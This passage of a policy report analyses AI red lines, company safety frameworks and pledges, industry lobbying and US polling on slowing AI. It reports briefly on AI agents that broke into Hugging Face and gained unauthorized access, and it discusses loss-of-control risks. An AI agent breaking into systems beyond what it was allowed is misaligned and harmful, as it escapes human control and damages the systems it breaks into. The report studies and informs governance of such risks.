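Their other cases are mixed too. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led regulators to agree on stricter capital requirements for banks through an existing committee in Basel, and countries then put those requirements into their own laws. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 strengthened national cyber authorities but produced no treaty. Governments adopted a pandemic agreement more than five years after the COVID-19 outbreak began. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that crises lead to better rules when institutions and expertise already exist, so they want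 governments to draft treaties now, including agreed red lines.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a small test of the argument, because safety researchers had warned that AI might escape control in this way.

| Date in 2026 | What followed |
|---|---|
| By 7 September | 15 US state attorneys general had demanded that evidence be preserved |
| September | Technology executives signed an agreement with Trump, mainly on self-regulation |
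| 21 September | The UN's scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling"; Finland, Norway and others issued their call |
| 23 September | AI executives briefed the Security Council |
| 25–26 September | The US and China announced an incident channel |
| 9 November | Six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call |

The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports the agreement between Trump and the executives. The break-in caused only some of what the table lists. Finland, Norway and the others referred to AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", which is clearly about incidents like the break-in. But several AI executives had also warned of self-improving AI that summer and called for a coordinated slowdown, and governments were responding to that too.

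Governments made many statements in those four months but adopted no binding limit. The US, whose refusal matters most, gave much the same answer in September 2026 as it had a year earlier. Its new channel with China covers a similar subject to the first convention after Chernobyl, but no published terms require either country to notify anyone.

The break-in killed nobody and did most people no harm, so someone who believes in the crisis argument can fairly reply that it was not the kind of crisis they meant. But that reply doesn't specify how large a disaster would have to be, and a loss-of-control disaster large enough to change American policy might also be too large to reverse. There was also no finished treaty text ready to sign in July, which makes the case for preparation stronger than the case for waiting.

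Limits do not always require a crisis. States banned blinding lasers, and the EU banned some uses of AI, without a disaster to prompt them. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves accept that coordination is possible in narrow areas. In March 2026 they recommended a back channel like the Cold War "red phones", and the US and China had announced one by September. The claim that only a crisis can produce limits applies best to limits on the leading powers' own frontier development.

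### The hopeful reading

Some observers expected more from Trump and Xi than their speeches suggested. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published eleven days before the Washington summit ended, advised readers not to rule out action by the two leaders. Worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of their agenda. The incident channel partly confirmed this modest forecast.

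Trump's rejection of a "globalist scheme" leaves room for a deal between two governments. He objected to international bodies controlling American AI, then agreed the same week to talk to China about AI's risks. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who sees the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability between the two powers more durable.

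Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that technology leaders' own warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. Koh was the US State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama. The leaders' warnings weaken one excuse for inaction, since a government can hardly say it is protecting an industry from rules the industry wants. But the industry is divided. According to The Brussels Times, the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, and Trump has so far sided with them.

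There is some historical precedent for setting up a communication channel before agreeing to a limit. In June 1963, the US and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, less than two months before they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. But they had already been negotiating over nuclear tests for years, while the US and China have barely begun to negotiate over AI. A channel is also useful only if the other side answers. After the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

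The pessimistic reading fits the past year better, because the US and China have made no specific commitment that would slow their own AI development. But they are in contact more often than in 2025, and their leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A written list of incidents each side must report would demand little of either government, and it would be the first specific AI obligation they had accepted toward each other.

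## What AI companies have promised, kept and lobbied for

Without binding international limits, frontier AI is restrained mainly by the limits that companies set for themselves. Companies have promised governments such limits since 2023. They have mostly kept the promises that required little sacrifice, but four of the largest companies have weakened the one that would require the most, a promise to stop if they could not make a model safe.

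### Promises in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- test models for dangers before release, with help from outsiders;
- share information about risks with governments and each other;
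- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-made sound and images;
- publish what their models can and cannot do;
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

None of these is a red line. A company could keep all eight promises and still build whatever it liked.

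*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had joined only five months before the cut-off.

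The companies did best on labelling AI-made content, averaging 92%, but many got full marks only because they made no sound or image models. They did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its models, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a detailed account of security measures could help thieves. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual abuse material. The audit therefore measures disclosure better than conduct. It also cannot show what companies would have done without the promises. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, for example, but they had a reason to do so anyway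 because it advertises their products.

The commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 came much closer to red lines. Sixteen companies, and later 20, promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, though each company would choose its own. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

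Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 12 companies with a published safety framework in early 2026, a year after the deadline, so at most 60% of the Seoul signatories had done what they promised. Mistral and Z.ai both signed in Seoul, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging them to publish full frameworks.

That advice comes from the Future of Life Institute's latest scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. In the grades below, "existential safety" covers how well a company is preparing for AI that people might be unable to control.

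| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The graders were not neutral, since the institute organised the 2023 pause letter and its panel included Stuart Russell, whose Berkeley centre helped to launch the Global Call. A panel less worried about AI might well have given higher marks. But one finding does not depend on anyone's standards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which all signed in Seoul, had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if they approached certain red lines. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system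 had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

### How a company's own red line works

A safety framework commits an AI company to testing its models for dangerous capabilities it has named and adding stronger safeguards once a model has one. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind.

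Anthropic's threshold for automated research is its nearest equivalent to a red line on recursive self-improvement. Under version 3.0 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses this threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) later explained that this means doubling the speed at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling the productivity of researchers. Productivity would probably double sooner, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers to run their experiments.

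When a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work, use AI to search the logs for problems, test the model for dangerous goals, and publish a report for at least one outside expert to review. It recommends that every developer at this level go further and make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could use them to cause one. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone.

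It is hard to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. Until February 2026 Anthropic also had a lower threshold, at which a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely. If a model reached it, the company had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the lower threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming hard and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later the new policy dropped that threshold.

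Anthropic had similar trouble assessing the risk from biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

An international limit that used these thresholds would have the same problem, but it could at least have someone other than the company do the measuring. A company that must pay for expensive safeguards, or even stop work, once its model crosses a threshold has an obvious incentive to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic itself cited this incentive as one of its arguments for changing the policy.

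### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if a careful company stopped while others went on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

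Anthropic (2026) also blamed the change on an anti-regulatory political climate and the cost of the safeguards its policy would eventually have required. It cited a study by RAND, a US research organisation, which found that nobody can currently protect model weights against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so will probably take help from national security agencies.

This is the reasoning of a player in an assurance game, and the new policy sets out when Anthropic would still hold back.

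| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily delay |

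This list omits the most likely situation, in which a close rival has weak safeguards or nobody can tell how good its safeguards are. The policy does not require Anthropic to delay anything in that case. The company has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that every AI company's safety commitments were worthless. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers accused the industry of "moving goalposts".

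Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, also disliked the change at first. They argued that an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed others to act. They expected far less effect from a report in which a company admits the risk is too high and then justifies releasing the model anyway. They also thought that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation to solve it.

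But they came to think it was better to drop the pledge than to keep one the company would not honour. They had never thought a pause likely. From its second version, the old policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. The pledge had therefore always been weaker than many people believed, and Anthropic had not corrected them.

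In place of the pledge, the company now publishes regular risk reports and a list of its own safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". By its own assessment, it has met at least one of these goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months ahead of schedule.

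The argument that it is not useful for one company to stop alone is convincing for a long halt when several rivals are close behind. But any company can make this argument, and it depends on the company that stops being more responsible than the ones that would overtake it. Most companies probably believe this about themselves. The argument is much weaker for short delays, and two companies have since slowed down without waiting for anyone else.

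OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

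Some reports described Anthropic's decision as a delay to a release, but ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) and Slashdot both say it affects training. That would make it a more serious step, because a company can still use an unreleased model to speed up its own research.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have lost much by slowing down. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Both companies acted under pressure, OpenAI after a public failure and Anthropic amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been close allies. Embarrassment may have slowed them more than any pledge did, though only for a while.

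### A restriction that Anthropic kept

In the same month that it dropped the pause, Anthropic kept two other limits. The US Defense Department wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to lift its contract's restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, three days after the new safety policy took effect, President Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The department also moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors.

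So a company will sometimes keep a red line even when a powerful government wants it removed. But Anthropic's red lines only limited how its models could be used. Refusing certain orders from one customer did not delay its next model or help a rival overtake it, whereas a pause would have risked both. States have likewise given up particular uses of a technology more readily than the technology itself.

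The restrictions also allowed a lot of military work. The US used an Anthropic chatbot to identify targets in its war with Iran, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised the company for "questionable military engagements". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, but gradually reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026. A government that dislikes one company's restrictions can look for another supplier, but switching would not avoid the restrictions if they bound every company.

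### Asking for limits on everyone

On 28 July 2026, about a week after the Hugging Face break-in became public, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. They worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The blogger Willison gives a later total of 1,324 and names Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, among the signatories.

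The statement asks the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, through both technical tools and new forms of governance. The signatories want the ability to slow down in case it ever becomes necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. The statement asks for less than a pause, and people who disagree about whether AI is already too dangerous can both support it. But without a set condition for using the tools, governments could build them and never slow anything.

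Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape the wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In September Amodei went further, proposing that companies give independent evaluators the kind of access their employees have, that democratic governments work with industry to control the pace of AI, and that the US seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. That month he and Altman also argued for common standards at the UN Security Council. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for US legislation, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Amodei still considers it "infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI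 development altogether.

A company can sincerely want a limit that also slows its rivals, even if it would not accept one alone. It may also want the limit for competitive advantage, since a slower race would help whoever is ahead at the time and chip restrictions fall mainly on Chinese competitors. A company also risks little by asking for regulation that the government is likely to refuse, and the request may deflect blame for continuing to develop AI.

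The money at stake makes it hard for any company to act first. Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion in a leaked share prospectus that also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could make safety decisions with confidence, but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

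That September, the Trump administration rejected a pause in a Treasury response quoted by Axios: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." On 29 September, Trump instead had OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing". The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

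In 2025, Wang and colleagues recommended that any new commitments be precise, suited to each kind of company, and open to public checking. The accord follows only a little of this advice. It calls for outside evaluators, but it is one page long and covers both Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, and the companies that train frontier models on them. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility. Companies that want a strong law risk this response when they sign a weak promise.

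### What the companies lobby for

Lobbying tests a company's sincerity better than public appeals do, because the company has to say which rules it would accept. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and it would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

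The draft is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call a few weeks earlier for governments to help control the pace of AI. A court that needs proof of imminent catastrophe would probably act too late to do that. Anthropic may have wanted a bill that could pass a Republican Congress and that Trump might sign. That would be a reasonable tactic, but it would still mean the company chose to ask for less in private than in public. The speed limits in Amodei's November outline are much stronger, but he published them after the leak and the elections, so they may reflect either his real preference or a change in what seemed politically possible.

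Other parts of the industry have spent heavily against regulation. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a new network of super PACs, which are campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. It started with $100 million to support politicians friendly to AI and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back, according to Fortune (2025). By April 2026 it said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the network still had $31 million available in July.

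One of its targets was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. The act requires frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which is much of what OpenAI and other companies had promised in Seoul. The network, which Brockman supported, attacked Bores for helping to make a version of OpenAI's promise compulsory, though Brockman's politics are not necessarily his company's.

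Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation is stronger evidence of sincerity than an essay, because it could help elect legislators who support stricter rules than the company wants. It also shows that the AI industry has no single position on regulation.

The industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November 2026 midterms and the pro-safety groups did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so some of the losing candidates would have lost no matter who paid for their advertisements, and Transformer found little sign that AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Still, the result suggests that the industry's spending of more than $100 million was not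 enough to secure a friendly Congress.

Transformer now thinks strong AI legislation is much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. An American law could not bind Chinese developers, but it would apply to all the American companies that say they cannot slow down alone. If Congress takes up a bill in 2027 with an enforceable limit on automated AI research, those companies will have to support it, oppose it or try to weaken it.

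## What the public wants, and whether it expects to be heeded

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, and most doubt that government policy will ensure its appropriate use. People can want limits without expecting to get them. Pollsters have often measured support for limits, mainly in the US, but have seldom asked whether people expect governments to adopt any.

### Support for slowing down

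AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). The second figure is less informative than it looks because hardly anyone argues for AI outside human control. China's president, for example, says he wants human control but has not accepted a limit on Chinese models.

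*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares this poll with four others from 2026. The percentages below are the shares of respondents who said AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Pollster and dates | Sample | Wording | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Companies should stop or slow down powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated" | 77% | not published | not published |
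| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% | 82% | 59% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI technology in the US is "developing too fast" | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | "the use of artificial intelligence is moving too quickly" | 59% | 64% | 54% |
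| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | "What should U.S. A.I. companies do" about the speed of research: stop or slow down | 55% | 68% | 41% |

Four of the five polls took place within three weeks of each other, so changes in opinion probably explain little of the difference in their results. Quinnipiac and CBS both asked what companies should do, but Quinnipiac gave a reason for slowing down and a point at which companies could speed up again. Only 14% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted to keep the current pace, compared with 37% in the CBS poll. The CBS poll is also the only one in which most Republicans did not give the cautious answer. Some Republicans may think AI is moving too fast without wanting anyone to make companies slow down.

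The best evidence on whether opinion is changing comes from a survey that questioned mostly the same people twice. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,330 adults said in February and March that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 68% of 1,320 adults said so in June and July. The change was not statistically significant. In both rounds, only 8% thought the government had done too much. Interviews ended on 19 July, just before the Hugging Face break-in became public, so the results don't reflect any effect it may have had on opinion.

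Support for regulation also does not show which red lines people want. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when they had to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. That suggests limits on how people use AI may be easier to explain to voters than limits on how AI behaves. Still, over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence just before the November midterms, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

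### How the question changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute, which conducts polls on AI regulation, tested some of these wording effects directly. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026 and asked them to choose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI. One policy was a temporary ban that would have stopped companies from building anything more powerful than today's systems until research proved it safe.

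| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

In response to one question, 63% of voters chose to ban more powerful AI, but only 21% did in response to another, so campaigners for a ban and their opponents can each cite an accurate figure. The two results are consistent if standards are most people's first choice and a ban is their second. The proposed standards included preventing AI from helping to make biological weapons and from evading human control, which are close to two of the Global Call's sample red lines, so someone who rejected the ban may still support red lines.

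The institute got even larger majorities when it asked people to agree or disagree with a single statement. 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it. People tend to agree with statements that sound sensible, and these mentioned no downsides. The second statement resembles the ban that only 21% preferred to standards, since both would hold back development until someone had shown it was safe. But the statement applied only to AI smarter than humans, so differences between the proposals may explain part of the gap in support.

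Support for stopping altogether varies just as widely. In September 2026, 12% chose to stop development in the CBS poll, while 30% in Quinnipiac's chose to stop it until its safety could be evaluated. In a Politico poll of over 2,000 adults that month, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify a pause (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). A year earlier, 64% had supported an "immediate pause" until developers proved the technology safe (Future of Life Institute, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025).

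In that last survey, people could support several policies at once. Since 73% also backed slow, heavily regulated development, at least 37% must have supported both that and an immediate pause. Many respondents were probably expressing a general wish for caution rather than choosing between policies.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits, wrote that only 5% of Americans supported the "status quo of fast, unregulated development". But Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the pollster's full report, found that 16% would let companies develop superhuman AI either through normal business processes, which are arguably the status quo, or as quickly as possible.

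The AI Policy Institute also described its results selectively. It wrote that every oversight measure it tested had more than 65% support among Republicans, but its own figures show 61% of them supporting government-led safety standards and 49% supporting coordination with allies. These sponsors described their results in flattering terms, but they did not invent the public's caution. Quinnipiac, Fox News and AP-NORC, which do not campaign for AI limits, also found majorities worried about the pace of AI.

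### The fear of falling behind China

President Trump's main argument against slowing down is that China would take the lead. Pollsters who ask Americans about this trade-off get different answers depending on how directly they describe the sacrifice.

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll, released in December 2025, in which 8 in 10 voters wanted to develop AI carefully and 2 in 10 wanted to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters who chose caution could still hope to keep the lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 poll in which Change Research told 2,702 registered voters that stricter regulation might mean losing the lead. A majority still preferred it, though stricter rules need not slow development much.

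In Politico's September poll, 63% thought there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but the public split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind (Goddard, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 2026). The likely reason is that many people want caution but would not give up the American lead for it. Worry is unlikely to have fallen by then, since YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported rising concern the same month.

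The split also follows party lines. Landymore reports that 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity, but only 44% of Trump voters wanted a pause, compared with 58% of Harris voters. Another 40% of Trump voters wanted to keep building powerful AI for its potential benefits. Trump voters who oppose a pause therefore often accept that the danger is real.

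None of these pollsters asked about the arrangement the Global Call proposes, in which China would have to slow down too. Some people who refused to fall behind might accept that if they believed China would keep its word. But in November 2026, 28% of Americans called China an enemy, another 32% called it unfriendly, and only 21% considered it friendly or an ally, according to YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026). A mutual limit would avoid the objection that America is slowing down alone, but campaigners would then have to persuade voters that the US could catch China cheating.

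### Whom people would put in charge

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale of importance, 78% rated monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher, and 72% did the same for American leadership in AI. The researchers then asked people whom they "would trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. Among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked either a multinational or a public–private partnership.

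Sargent and colleagues conclude that Americans can see AI as a contest between nations and still trust international bodies to oversee it. This is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. A public–private partnership could be entirely American. The question was also about who should run AI systems, not who should inspect them. The most popular single answer was "none of the above", which the researchers treat as having no opinion, but some respondents may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list.

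Their statistical model relates views about the race to these choices, with a coefficient b for each pairing of attitude and arrangement. Raising an attitude by n points multiplies the odds of choosing that arrangement over "none of the above" by e^(bn), with other measured factors held constant. The table gives the effect of a five-point rise.

| Attitude that is five points stronger | Odds of choosing a multinational partnership | Odds of choosing the US government |
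|---|---|---|
| AI needs monitoring | 2.8 times as high | 1.7 times as high |
| The US should lead in AI | 2.2 times as high | 3.2 times as high |
| Chinese leadership would be worrying | no significant effect | 2.0 times as high |

People who wanted American leadership were more willing to choose a multinational partnership over nothing, but wanting American leadership increased support for the US government even more. Fear of China increased support only for the US government and private firms. If Trump's warnings about China make more people afraid of it, they could make international oversight less appealing relative to those two options without making anyone less keen on oversight itself.

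In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people most often wanted international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, with national regulators a very close second. The word "scientific" may have attracted more support than "international". When the AI Policy Institute asked about coordinating safety standards with allies, 55% were in favour and 26% against, among the weakest results for any safeguard it tested. This fits the treaty experiments, in which Americans showed a clear preference for safety but not for international rules.

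Americans also have little trust in political parties or companies to handle AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% said neither main party could be trusted to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Only 27% trusted businesses in general to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025, according to Gallup (2026). Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%. Distrust of companies is a good reason to want binding limits, but people who distrust every institution may oppose whichever one a treaty puts in charge.

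### Outside the United States

People in many other countries are more enthusiastic. In 34 of 37 countries that Gallup polled, more adults felt positive than negative about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In 25 of them, most adults who knew about AI expected it to improve their daily lives.

Gallup's figures measure feelings about AI, not support for limits on it. People can be enthusiastic about AI and still want it limited. In the Future of Life Institute's American survey, 67% called solving major scientific problems a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 64% wanted it built only after it was proven safe, or never. Still, enthusiasm may affect what governments ask for. Where most people expect AI to improve their lives, a government has more reason to seek access to it than to use its diplomatic influence to restrict it.

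Public opinion in some foreign countries also matters more than in others for a limit on frontier AI. Chinese opinion is the most relevant after American opinion, but the Chinese government does not have to win competitive elections. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, so there is little sign of public pressure on Beijing to sign a treaty.

### Do people expect limits?

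In a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,064 American adults from 13 to 15 May 2026, two-thirds said that US government policy certainly or probably would not make sure that people use AI appropriately (CBS News, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026). Most Democrats and independents were doubtful, while Republicans were roughly divided.

This is the clearest evidence of public doubt, but it concerns one government and a vague aim. People have different ideas of what is appropriate. Someone could doubt that policy would stop students cheating but still expect a ban on AI-controlled nuclear launch to hold. Republicans had more reason to be hopeful because their party held the White House, so some of the doubt may be about Trump and could change with the next president.

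Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Of these, 67% expected someone to develop superhuman AI, and 23% expected something to prevent it. This second group included people who expected technical obstacles to prevent it, so fewer than 23% expected governments to do so.

Since 64% said superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe or never be built, at least 31% of adults must have held that view and expected someone to build it anyway. They did not necessarily all expect to be ignored, since some may have thought developers would prove it safe first. But about half of respondents expected advanced AI to arrive quickly and with minimal safeguards.

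The survey's introduction may have increased these expectations. In it, respondents read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build superhuman AI, and that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

No published poll seems to have asked people directly whether countries will agree to limits on AI or obey them. The nearest evidence is Li's finding that Americans and Chinese each trust the other's government least on AI. A better survey would ask people whether they want a particular red line, how many of their fellow citizens they think want it, whether they expect the US and China to sign it, and whether they expect each to comply. Without such a survey, the claim that the public expects AI treaties to fail is only an inference from its low opinion of governments and companies.

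### Could doubt be self-fulfilling?

In the assurance game, mistaken doubt about a rival can start a race that neither side wanted. Doubt could also discourage voters and legislators from working for a limit they support.

Research on climate change shows that people can badly underestimate each other's support for action. In *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed almost 130,000 people in 125 countries and found that 69% said they would give 1% of their household income each month to fight global warming. On average, people guessed that 43% of their compatriots would do so, and they underestimated the share in every country.

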